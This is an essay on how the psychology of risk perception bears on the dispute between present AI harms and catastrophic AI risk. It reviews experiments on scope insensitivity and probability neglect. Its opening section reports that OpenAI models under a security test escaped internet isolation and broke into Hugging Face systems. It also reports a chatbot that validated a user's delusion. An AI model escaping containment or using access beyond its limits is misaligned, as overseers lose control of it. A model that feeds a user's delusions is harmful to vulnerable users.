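# How the psychology of risk perception shapes the choice between present AI harms and AI catastrophe

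## Four tendencies in risk judgment and the dispute over AI priorities

The psychology of risk perception is the study of how people judge the likelihood and severity of a harm, and how much they would give up to avoid it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that these judgments depart from simple arithmetic in regular ways. People who disagree about which AI harms should take priority now use these findings to explain one another's views. Some want to deal first with present harms, meaning documentable damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfake abuse or harm to chatbot users. Others put catastrophic risk first, meaning the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction.

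### A hospital admission and a forecast

A 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis began using OpenAI's ChatGPT after a long stretch on call without sleep. She wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself behind. The chatbot's replies included a warning that a full copy of him was not possible, talk of "digital resurrection tools", and the lines "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, reviewed her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped the delusion form. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, theirs is probably the first clinical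 description of such a case in a peer-reviewed journal.

The cause of the woman's episodes is uncertain, even with a log and two hospital stays as evidence. She took prescription stimulants, had a mood disorder and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her second episode, three months after the first, arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot's role may have been more coincidental than causal.

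Many similar claims are now before American courts. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that the company called its products safe even though they encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Families are suing too, including that of Mathias Habib, who died at 15. He painted, liked photography and made peace among his friends (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). These claims are still allegations, but they concern identifiable people.

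The forecast dates from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave in line with human goals), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as low but fears later systems that improve themselves, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026). Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Nobody has observed the event these researchers fear, and nobody would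 survive an extinction to record it.

The two camps can interpret the same events differently. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) describes how Coxon and Hubinger took such break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe, while some security specialists saw a faster version of a problem they had worked on for decades.

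The present-harms camp wants companies to answer for the systems they have already built and governments to protect the rights of the people those systems affect. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes this case. So does Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which prioritizes suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies are known to make possible. The catastrophic-risk camp wants safeguards in place before much more capable systems exist, and often wants development to slow down until those safeguards exist. Maxwell notes that more than 1,300 AI workers asked the US government for such measures in a July 2026 letter.

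Many people worry about both present harms and catastrophe. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued for attention to both. They discuss a statement on extinction, signed by more than 100 AI professors, that proposed making AI a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, not above them. Loi and colleagues also say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object that talk of imagined catastrophes draws attention and money away from concrete harms. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis.

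### Expected loss, and why it is disputed

Comparing a harm that has happened with one that might happen requires a common measure. The usual one is expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a book chapter by Yudkowsky, a prominent member of the catastrophic-risk camp, describes an investment with a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. The expected gain per round is $9.80 and the expected loss is $20, so an investor loses $10.20 a round on average. But after 20 rounds, about two in three investors will not have had a single loss, and the investment will look reliably profitable to them.

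The same multiplication works with lives. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, the expected loss among the roughly 8 billion people now alive is 800 million deaths. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000. The result depends almost entirely on the probability, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate it.

Psychologists use expected loss as a benchmark because it yields exact predictions. Doubling either the number of potential victims or the probability of harm doubles the expected loss. A researcher can change one of these numbers, hold the other fixed, and measure any gap between the change in people's concern and the change in expected loss.

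It does not follow that people ought to rank hazards this way. Householders buy fire insurance knowing that, on average, they will pay in more than they get back, and few would call this a mistake, since losing a house can ruin a family and a premium cannot. Loi and colleagues go further and reject expected loss as the master measure for AI policy. They give several reasons:

- Rights are not quantities. On a rights-based view, a benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of somebody's basic rights, so the violation does not belong in a sum at all.
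- The theory works best with observed frequencies, like those of coin flips. Probabilities of an AI catastrophe are personal judgments, and a formula gives them a precision that they lack.
- Even a 1% chance of affecting a virtually infinite number of future people will, once multiplied, swamp any concern about the present.
- The method may favor dangers with short, easily modeled causes. A slide from rights violations to weakened democracy to a failure of countries to cooperate could also end in collapse, and it gets less attention. (They concede that this point needs empirical research.)

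The objection about future generations applies to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. It has little force against Hubinger, whose figure of 10% within a decade implies an enormous expected loss even if only living people are counted. The objection about personal judgments matters far more to Hubinger's argument, because a reader who thinks the 10% is a guess has little reason to calculate an expected loss from it. But declining to name a probability does not avoid the problem, since a government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as though the danger were small.

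### Heuristics, biases and the four tendencies

A heuristic is a method of thought that quickly gives a good approximate answer, and a bias is the systematic error that comes with it. Because the error is systematic, it does not cancel out across a large group as random errors tend to. Yudkowsky introduces both terms with a classic result in which most people wrongly say that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words that begin with R are easier to recall.

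Davies and Roy-Stang, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), quote a stricter definition, on which a cognitive bias reliably distorts people's picture of things "compared to some aspect of objective reality". This definition is hard to apply to opinions about AI catastrophe, because nobody can look up its true probability the way they can count the words with an R in a dictionary. Calling such an opinion biased therefore takes some further argument. This is one reason to speak of four tendencies for now and leave open whether each is an error.

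Scope insensitivity is the tendency for concern, or willingness to pay, to grow far less than the number of victims. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt from a 2018 draft, describes it as a failure of intuitive judgment to respond to orders of magnitude. For example, someone might give $20 after a fire destroys one family's home and $20 again after a flood destroys two thousand homes.

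Availability is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It can make people fear a danger too little as well as too much. In The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, gave the example of New Orleans residents who remembered officials overstating earlier dangers and so might decide that they had nothing to fear from Hurricane Katrina.

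Researchers use the term "dread" for a group of qualities that, in rating studies, make a hazard feel worse than its death toll suggests. A dreaded hazard is uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic and involuntary. For example, an airline passenger might be afraid at takeoff after driving to the airport without worry. A separate group of qualities in the same studies, called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects or poorly understood.

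Probability neglect is reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. For example, a swimmer neglects probability if he stays on the beach after hearing the word "shark" and would do so whether the odds of an attack were one in a thousand or one in ten million. Sunstein attributes this to strong emotion, which draws people's attention to the bad outcome and away from its odds.

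Each tendency departs from expected loss at a different point. Scope insensitivity affects how people judge the size of a harm. Availability affects their estimate of its probability, and probability neglect affects how much weight they give that estimate. Dread responds to control and consent, which expected loss does not include. It is therefore the hardest of the four to dismiss as a mistake, since a person can reasonably object more to a danger that somebody else imposes than to an equal danger freely chosen.

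### Which camp each tendency could favor

Each of the four tendencies can be attributed to either camp about as easily. A quick reading would assign availability and scope insensitivity to the present-harms camp, on the grounds that its members respond to vivid cases and are unmoved by billions of hypothetical deaths. It would assign dread and probability neglect to the catastrophic-risk camp, on the grounds that its members respond to a terrifying picture and forget to ask about the odds. The entries in the table are possibilities, and only evidence can show which of them occur and how strongly.

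| Tendency | How it could favor present harms | How it could favor catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope insensitivity | Eight billion deaths cause little more concern than a few, so extinction loses most of its numerical weight | Discrimination or fraud that affects millions causes little more concern than a single case, so the total seems minor |
| Availability | Lawsuits and named victims come easily to mind; nobody remembers an extinction | Films about killer robots and headlines about doom come easily to mind |
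| Dread | A child's death after conversations with a chatbot seems fatal, involuntary and beyond the parents' control | Loss of control over AI would be uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic and involuntary for everyone |
| Probability neglect | One shocking case causes alarm regardless of how rare such cases are among all users | The thought of extinction causes the same alarm at one in a million as at 10% |

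Availability could bias judgments of extinction risk in either direction, and the arguments for each are speculative. Yudkowsky argued that people probably underestimate the risk because humanity has never been through an extinction, comparing them to residents of flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can come. Davies and Roy-Stang repeat that argument but add that repeated headlines about doom could make people overestimate the danger, and that repeated assurances from companies could make them underestimate it. The balance may also shift with the news, which can make an event come to mind easily even if nobody has experienced it. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability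 of human extinction.

### Kinds of evidence

Reasoning alone will not fill in the table, and no single method can do it either.

Choice experiments come closest to isolating a tendency. Researchers vary the number of victims or the probability of a harm, often between randomly assigned groups, and compare what people choose or say they would pay. Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about cause. But the stakes are usually small or hypothetical, and most of these experiments don't involve AI, so applying their results to AI is an inference. Research on availability also compares people's estimates of how often something happens with official records or the amount of news coverage.

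Psychologists identified dread and unknown risk as separate groups of qualities by having people rate many hazards on many scales, then using statistics to find which ratings rose and fell together. This method can show that people fear hazards with certain qualities more, but not whether they are wrong to do so.

Surveys measure what people say they think about AI at a given time, and the answers can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. A survey experiment, which shows different material to randomly assigned groups, can test whether reading about extinction lowers concern about discrimination or fraud. But it measures the effect of a short text on an answer given minutes later, and years of news may have a different effect.

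In expert elicitation, specialists give numerical estimates under a set procedure. Hubinger's figure is not an example, since it was a personal view posted online. The results show how widely experts disagree and how much their estimates shift when the question changes, but they cannot show which expert is right about an event without precedent.

Position papers and open letters give the reasons each camp is willing to defend, and readers can check whether those reasons are sound. But these documents are poor evidence of how many people share a view or how any of them came to hold it.

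## Experiments on the number of victims: scope insensitivity

### Birds, refugees and pandas

The best-known experiment on scope insensitivity followed the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Exxon faced claims for damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see and that had no market price. Economists proposed to value the wildlife by contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state how much they would pay for some benefit. Exxon hired researchers at the Research Triangle Institute to test whether the method was accurate.

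Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave questionnaires to 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Respondents read about migrating waterfowl that died after landing in ponds of waste oil, and about a rule that would make companies cover the ponds with nets. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in whether the rule would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. On average, people offered to pay $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The median was $25 in all three groups, and answers varied so much within each group that chance could easily explain the differences between the averages.

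Exxon stood to gain from this result, since a survey that yields the same price for 2,000 birds and 200,000 is a poor basis for calculating damages. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that the team chose its topics without guidance from Exxon. William Desvousges remembered answering a request for proposals in which Exxon listed ideas it wanted researchers to study, but he also remembered expecting the survey to pass "such a simple test". The team discarded about 29% of the answers, including blanks, implausibly large sums and zeros from people who objected to the exercise. Other rules for discarding answers led to much the same result. A companion experiment with 1,607 people also found that they would pay no more to limit the effects of all oil spills than those of small ones.

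Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students whether to send a water-purification plane to camps in Zaire, where refugees from Rwanda were dying of a waterborne disease. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in a camp of any size. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.46 when the camp held 11,000 refugees and at 4.54 when it held 250,000. They chose to send the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These figures leave out students who wrongly thought that the plane would save more lives in a small camp. The study fixed the number of lives saved and varied the number at risk, the reverse of the bird survey.

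In a smaller study by the same team, 54 students compared aid programs with proposals for roads and jobs in an imaginary home country. Each aid program would save 4,500 refugees, and the students again slightly preferred the one for the smaller camp.

Only one of these two results has been replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated both studies with a total of 4,799 people in the US and the UK. The plane study gave the original result twice. The study with roads and jobs gave the opposite result three times, with participants preferring to save 4,500 people in the larger camp. This may be partly because the plane scenarios stated how much of a camp's need the plane would help to meet (from 5% to 50% in a small camp, from 5% to 7% in a large one), while the other study gave only the size of the camp. People may value a rescue less in a large disaster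 mainly when they see how small the percentage is. Ziano and colleagues also suggest that participants' knowledge, their ideology or a wish to put their own country first could have affected the results.

In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Hsee and Rottenstreich examined when people do respond to numbers. Participants said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. Some saw each panda as a cute picture, which encouraged them to go by their feelings, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Others saw each panda as a dot. Participants offered more for four dots than for one, but hardly more for four pictures than for one. Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that people who rely on feeling react to the difference between nothing and something but barely to any further increase, while people who calculate respond more evenly. FORRT's database of repeated studies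 lists only one replication in its entry *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*. It had a mixed outcome and tested a different experiment from the same article, on music books and cash, so the panda result is less well supported than its fame suggests.

### Why the number makes so little difference

*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) explains the bird result by the image the question brings to mind. A respondent probably imagines a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and chooses a dollar figure based on how bad that image feels. The image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the dollar figure is too.

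They think that people who judge several cases with different numbers do notice the numbers, but tend to add them as one more consideration instead of multiplying by them. In unpublished research, Kahneman and Ritov asked people about falling populations of various species. A steeper fall raised the contribution by about the same amount for popular species as for unpopular ones. If people had multiplied, the increase would have been larger for the popular species.

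Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare lives to the brightness of a lamp. Adding one candle to a dark room makes an obvious difference, and adding one to a bright room makes almost none. Psychologists often describe such sensations with a power function, which for victims can take this form:

v(n) = n^b

Here n is the number of victims, v is how serious the loss feels, and b is a number that researchers estimate from people's judgments. Twice as many deaths feel twice as bad if b is 1, but if b is below 1, each further death adds less to v than the one before.

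Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite research on war deaths that put the exponent b at 0.32. With that value, cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 lowers v by about 2.3, from 11.4 to 9.1, while cutting a toll from 99,000 to 98,000 lowers it by only about 0.13. Both reductions save 1,000 people, but the one in the smaller disaster feels about 18 times as valuable. (They also write that, at 0.32, a war with nine times the deaths seems about three times as bad, but the formula gives about two.) The exponent can change with how the deaths are presented. When researchers gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, b rose to 0.99, which makes v almost exactly proportional to the number of deaths.

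In an article for the British Academy, the psychologist Christopher Olivola suggests that the curve arises because people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill few people, so people notice differences between small tolls but not between huge ones. It follows that sensitivity should vary between countries, depending on the disasters their people are used to. Extinction should also seem little worse than a disaster that killed most of humanity, because both would exceed every toll anyone has heard of.

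People may also judge by the proportion of lives saved. Saving 4,500 people means saving 41% of a camp of 11,000 but only 1.8% of a camp of 250,000. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this by asking 165 students for the minimum number of lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. The diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% set the same minimum for all three diseases, with a median of 100. Only 10% kept to a strict proportion, so most students seem to have considered both the number and the proportion of lives saved.

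Proportion may also explain why a single named victim attracts so much help. Jenni and Loewenstein studied why people spend more to save identified victims than to save an equal number of unidentified ones. They found that the main cause was the high proportion of people at risk who could be saved. For example, freeing the only miner trapped underground saves everyone at risk there.

### Do better surveys find sensitivity to scope?

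Many economists thought the bird survey's results reflected bad questionnaire design more than how people value things. Richard Carson, a leading defender of contingent valuation, argues that careful design can fix many of the method's alleged problems and that its findings mostly agree with economic theory. In 1993 an expert panel set up by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration said that contingent valuation surveys should pass a scope test, in which people asked about a larger benefit must offer to pay more than a separate group asked about a smaller one.

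In some surveys, people do offer more money when the risk is larger. Kahneman and colleagues report one that Carson and Robert Mitchell described, on the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water. People offered $3.78 to deal with a small risk and $15.23 for one about 600 times larger. Carson took results like this as evidence of sensitivity to scope, but Kahneman and colleagues considered the response far too weak to fit economic theory.

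The exponent b of the power function allows such results to be compared. If the number of victims grows by a factor k and the payment by a factor r, then b = log r / log k. The table gives b for the bird survey and for three other studies that Kahneman and colleagues discuss.

| What people would pay for | Growth in number | Growth in payment | Implied b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.10 times | 0.02 |
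| Protecting wilderness areas | 57 times | 1.28 times | 0.06 |
| Reducing risk from drinking water | 600 times | 4.0 times | 0.22 |
| Preventing non-fatal road injuries | 3 times | 1.29 times | 0.23 |

Kahneman and colleagues use the road-injury study as an example of insensitivity, but its exponent is almost the same as that of Carson and Mitchell's water study. The two sides disagree less about the data than about how much the amount people will pay should rise with scope. A scope test requires only a detectable increase. Kahneman and colleagues prefer a stricter standard from the economist Peter Diamond, which requires the price of a whole to equal the price of one part plus the price of the other part once people have the first.

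Many households could not afford to pay in strict proportion to the risk. A household that offers $3.78 for the smaller water risk would need to offer about $2,270 for the larger one. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the sums people name are too small for tight budgets to explain the pattern. This reply is convincing for the bird payments, which hardly rose at all, but less convincing for the water payments.

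Survey design also affects how sensitive people appear to be to numbers. Boyle, in the 2010 version of the bird study, notes that each respondent saw just one number, while shoppers can compare products side by side. Surveys that show the same person several levels of a benefit tend to find more sensitivity, although they may exaggerate what people would actually pay. Kahneman and colleagues agree that people give numbers more weight when they see them together, but disagree that better questionnaires will eliminate the problem.

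The argument has continued for decades. According to the OECD, contingent valuation remains controversial after thousands of studies, and the economist Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless" in 2012. Desvousges and colleagues had thanked Hausman and Schkade as fellow researchers working for Exxon. Exxon's funding of researchers on one side of the dispute does not make their arguments wrong, but it is worth knowing about.

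### Extinction and near-extinction

None of these experiments involved the death of everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied that case with 2,507 people from the British public, the US public and the University of Oxford's student body. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which there are three possible outcomes:

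- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who put A first and C last, usually a large majority, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. Choosing the second difference means treating extinction as uniquely bad, presumably because humanity can recover from B but has no future after C. Parfit believed this was the right answer but that most people would reject it.

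Most people did reject it. Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider long-term consequences, and in a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

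| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain description | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect what comes later. The zebra and sterilization versions fit this conclusion because both draw less attention to people dying, although the effect of sterilization just missed statistical significance in the US sample. The other two versions are harder to interpret. Participants in the reminder version read that humanity could recover from B but not from C, which is close to giving them the argument for choosing B to C. The reminder's effect shows that many people accept this consideration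 once somebody raises it, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

The majority's answer is correct if every person now alive counts equally and nobody else counts. With a population of eight billion, 6.4 billion more people die in B than in A, and another 1.6 billion die in C, so the first difference is four times as large as the second. The answer shows scope insensitivity only if future people should be counted too.

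A power function would shrink the gap between B and C. With b at 0.32, near-extinction would feel 93% as bad as extinction, instead of 80%. But this extra flattening isn't needed to explain the majority's answer.

In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% said extinction would be bad, and on average participants rated work to reduce the risk as somewhat more important to fund than areas such as education and health care. Coleman and colleagues have studied how much priority people give to preventing extinction, which is a different question from how bad they think it would be.

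### What this implies for AI harms

If these results carry over to AI, the power function, again with b at 0.32, gives a rough estimate of the distortion. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would involve 8,000 times as many deaths as one that killed a million, but would feel only about 18 times as bad. By the same formula, a million cases of fraud or discrimination would feel about 83 times as serious as one case. If people judge mainly by a mental image, a million cases might feel hardly worse than one, particularly if people see the name and photograph of the single victim but only a statistic for the million.

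When people compare death tolls directly, scope insensitivity leads them to underweight the larger one more. This tends to weaken the case for putting catastrophic risk first, insofar as that case rests on the number of deaths. Among present harms, scope insensitivity leads people to give more weight to the publicized case than to widespread damage that nobody reports. A wrongful denial of benefits that quietly affects a million people may get less attention than one lawsuit, even though its expected loss is far greater.

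People who instead judge harm by the proportion of people affected may underrate a widespread present harm without underrating extinction. A million people harmed among a billion users is 0.1%, which sounds negligible. Extinction kills everyone by definition, so a policy that prevented it would save 100% of the people at risk.

People respond least to the number of victims in experiments where each participant sees only one number. Most people hear about AI in a similar way, one news story at a time. A minister or foundation comparing several harms on one page can more easily notice that one affects a thousand times as many people as another.

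### Insensitivity to numbers and moral views about numbers

Someone who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 may not have grasped the numbers, or may think the payment shouldn't depend on them. Some of the people who offered nothing in the bird survey explained that oil companies should pay for the nets. Desvousges and colleagues left these answers out of the averages, which was reasonable for their purposes, but the answers are moral positions about responsibility. A person could also object to careless companies and offer $25 to make them stop, however many birds died.

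One way to tell the two apart is to show people the numbers together and see whether they stand by their answer. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues did this with the students who had set minimums for the three diseases. They asked the students to rank treatments that would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000, or 20,000 of 290,000. Most ranked them by the number of lives saved, although most had earlier required treatments for deadlier diseases to save far more lives. So for many of the students, the earlier answers did not reflect a principle. About 16% still ranked the treatments by the proportion of people saved, and some of them may really believe that proportion matters.

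The rights-based view that Loi and colleagues defend would pass this kind of check. People who hold it can agree that a million violations are worse than one, so seeing the totals side by side would not change their minds.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues identify errors by the standard that "a life is a life" in most circumstances, which is also a moral view. Some people think very large losses are more than proportionally bad because they can destroy a whole society, a view that would call for a b above 1.

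The same caution applies to extinction. Half of the British participants who read the reminder about humanity's long-term future still judged the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead to be greater than the step from 80% dead to extinction. Some may have skimmed the reminder, but their answer also fits a familiar position in population ethics, that a catastrophe is bad for the people it kills but not for those who never come to exist because of it. Philosophers dispute this position, but people who hold it can give that answer without overlooking the number of victims.

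## Experiments on likelihood: probability neglect

### How people weight probabilities

When researchers keep a harm the same and change its odds, people's choices usually change too little. People tend to choose as though small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller, which psychologists call probability weighting. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a formula for it as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risks:

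w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the probability, w(p) is the weight people give it in a decision, and researchers estimate g from people's choices. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman put g at 0.69. With a 1% chance of a loss, p^g is about 0.0417 and (1 − p)^g is about 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which becomes 1.0508 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.040, so a 1% chance of a loss gets about the weight that a 4% chance ought to have.

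| Probability of the loss | Weight in the decision | Weight divided by probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 0.00007 | 72 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.111 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.170 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.328 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.454 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.945 | 0.95 |

The top row is an extrapolation, because Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did not test probabilities below 1%. The other rows show that probability still matters a good deal after weighting. A 10% chance counts for about four times as much as a 1% chance, when it should count for ten times as much.

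Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people may react to a 1% chance of it almost as they would to a 99% chance. He thought strong emotion makes odds affect people far less than they should, not that people are always indifferent to odds. He admitted that in practice it is often hard to tell probability neglect from availability, since a vivid example can also make a disaster seem more likely.

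### Shocks, kisses and cash

Sunstein's clearest evidence came from a 2001 article by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who later ran the panda experiment. Participants imagined taking part in a study that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Others imagined a study with some chance of a $20 penalty. They all stated the most they would pay to get out of it. These were the median answers:

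| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | Growth in price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |

Ordinary probability weighting explains the prices for the penalty quite well. Multiplying $20 by the weights in the earlier table gives about $0.80 and $18.90. The same weights do not explain the prices for the shock. If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 42 cents, but people offered $7.

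One weakness of this comparison is that people can multiply a $20 penalty by the odds, but a shock has no dollar value to multiply. Someone with no idea what a shock is worth might offer a few dollars at any probability, without feeling much fear. Later research makes it less likely that this explains the whole difference. *Feeling the numbers* (2014) describes people being less sensitive to the odds of winning a $100 voucher for a romantic dinner than to the odds of winning $100 off an electricity bill, even though both prizes have a price. *Money does not stink* matched monetary losses to what participants would pay to avoid an unpleasant smell, and participants were still less sensitive to probability when gambling with smells than with money.

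Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested a pleasant outcome by asking 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when there was only a 1% chance of getting either prize, 70% did. They again attributed the difference to emotion, arguing that a small chance of something exciting feels like much more than a small chance of cash.

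This result did not replicate in *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which gave the same choice to 7,218 people in many countries. 47% chose the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% chose it when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. The effect was −0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.74 in the original. The original result came from 14 people out of 20 against 7 out of 20, and it would not have been statistically significant if one person in each group had chosen differently.

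Klein and his colleagues tried to replicate the kiss result but not the shock result, and FORRT's entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists no other replication of the article. The shock result therefore has no direct replication on record. It still deserves less confidence than before 2018, because it shared an article and an explanation with the kiss result, which failed to replicate.

Research on medical choices provides better support. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) had the same people choose between options with medical side effects and between options with monetary losses. People paid less attention to the odds when choosing between side effects. This could mean that emotion distorts the weighting function further, or that people ignore probability entirely.

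Suter, Pachur and Hertwig compared these two explanations in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* and found that people facing side effects were more likely to follow a rule that ignores probability. A patient following such a rule might refuse whichever drug has the worst possible side effect, however rare it is. *The neural basis of risky choice with affective outcomes* describes the difference as a more strongly curved weighting function, in which probability still has some influence. A sharply curved function is almost flat in the middle, so the two explanations often predict the same choices. Under both explanations, people respond less to probability when the outcome is medical.

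### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein ran an experiment on a question that the US Environmental Protection Agency was then facing. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. Half of the descriptions only mentioned cancer, and the others called it "very gruesome and intensely painful" and said it ate away at the internal organs. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reported a repeat of the experiment at Harvard Law School. The table gives the average offers.

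| Students and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Growth in offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 times |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 | $241 | 1.8 times |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 times |
| Harvard, gruesome | $211 | $250 | 1.2 times |

A tenfold increase in risk never came close to producing a tenfold increase in the offer. This finding is solid, at least for law students and hypothetical payments. The evidence that emotion caused it is much weaker. In Chicago, the gap between the two descriptions was not statistically significant, and it appears only when the increase in offers is measured in percentages. In dollars, the higher risk added nearly as much to the average offer with the gruesome description ($108) as with the plain one ($123).

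The Harvard figures fit the theory better, but some of the groups had as few as 13 people, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser called the Chicago sample too small for firm conclusions. (They give a median of $200 for the Chicago students who read the gruesome description of the smaller risk, while Sunstein's original article gives $100.) They suggest that the word "cancer" alone may frighten people enough to make them less sensitive to the odds, which would explain why the plain description did not produce a tenfold difference either.

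People can be insensitive to small probabilities even when they are not frightened. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people were willing to pay about the same premium to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one of these numbers, as in the bird survey. Most people have no feeling for whether one in a million is a lot or a little, so when they see it on its own, they interpret it only as "small".

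Sunstein also cites experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues on radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a gas that seeps into basements from the ground. At the same level of risk, people felt far more threatened by the nuclear waste, and the difference was almost as large as the effect of multiplying the risk by 4,000. Sunstein and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to outrage, which people feel when somebody else has created the danger. But householders have a reason to be angry at a company that buries waste nearby, while nobody is to blame for natural radon, so this is a less clear case of error than the electric shock experiments.

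### Panic and indifference

Probability neglect can make people ignore a danger as well as exaggerate it. Sunstein argued that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" instead of asking how likely harm is. In experiments on insurance against unlikely disasters, answers fell into two clusters. Below a certain probability, people treated the risk as zero and would pay little or nothing. Above it, they would pay much more than the expected loss. In another study, 90 percent of people who considered a 0.00000025 (one in four million) chance of dying in a car accident on any given trip said they wouldn't wear a seat belt.

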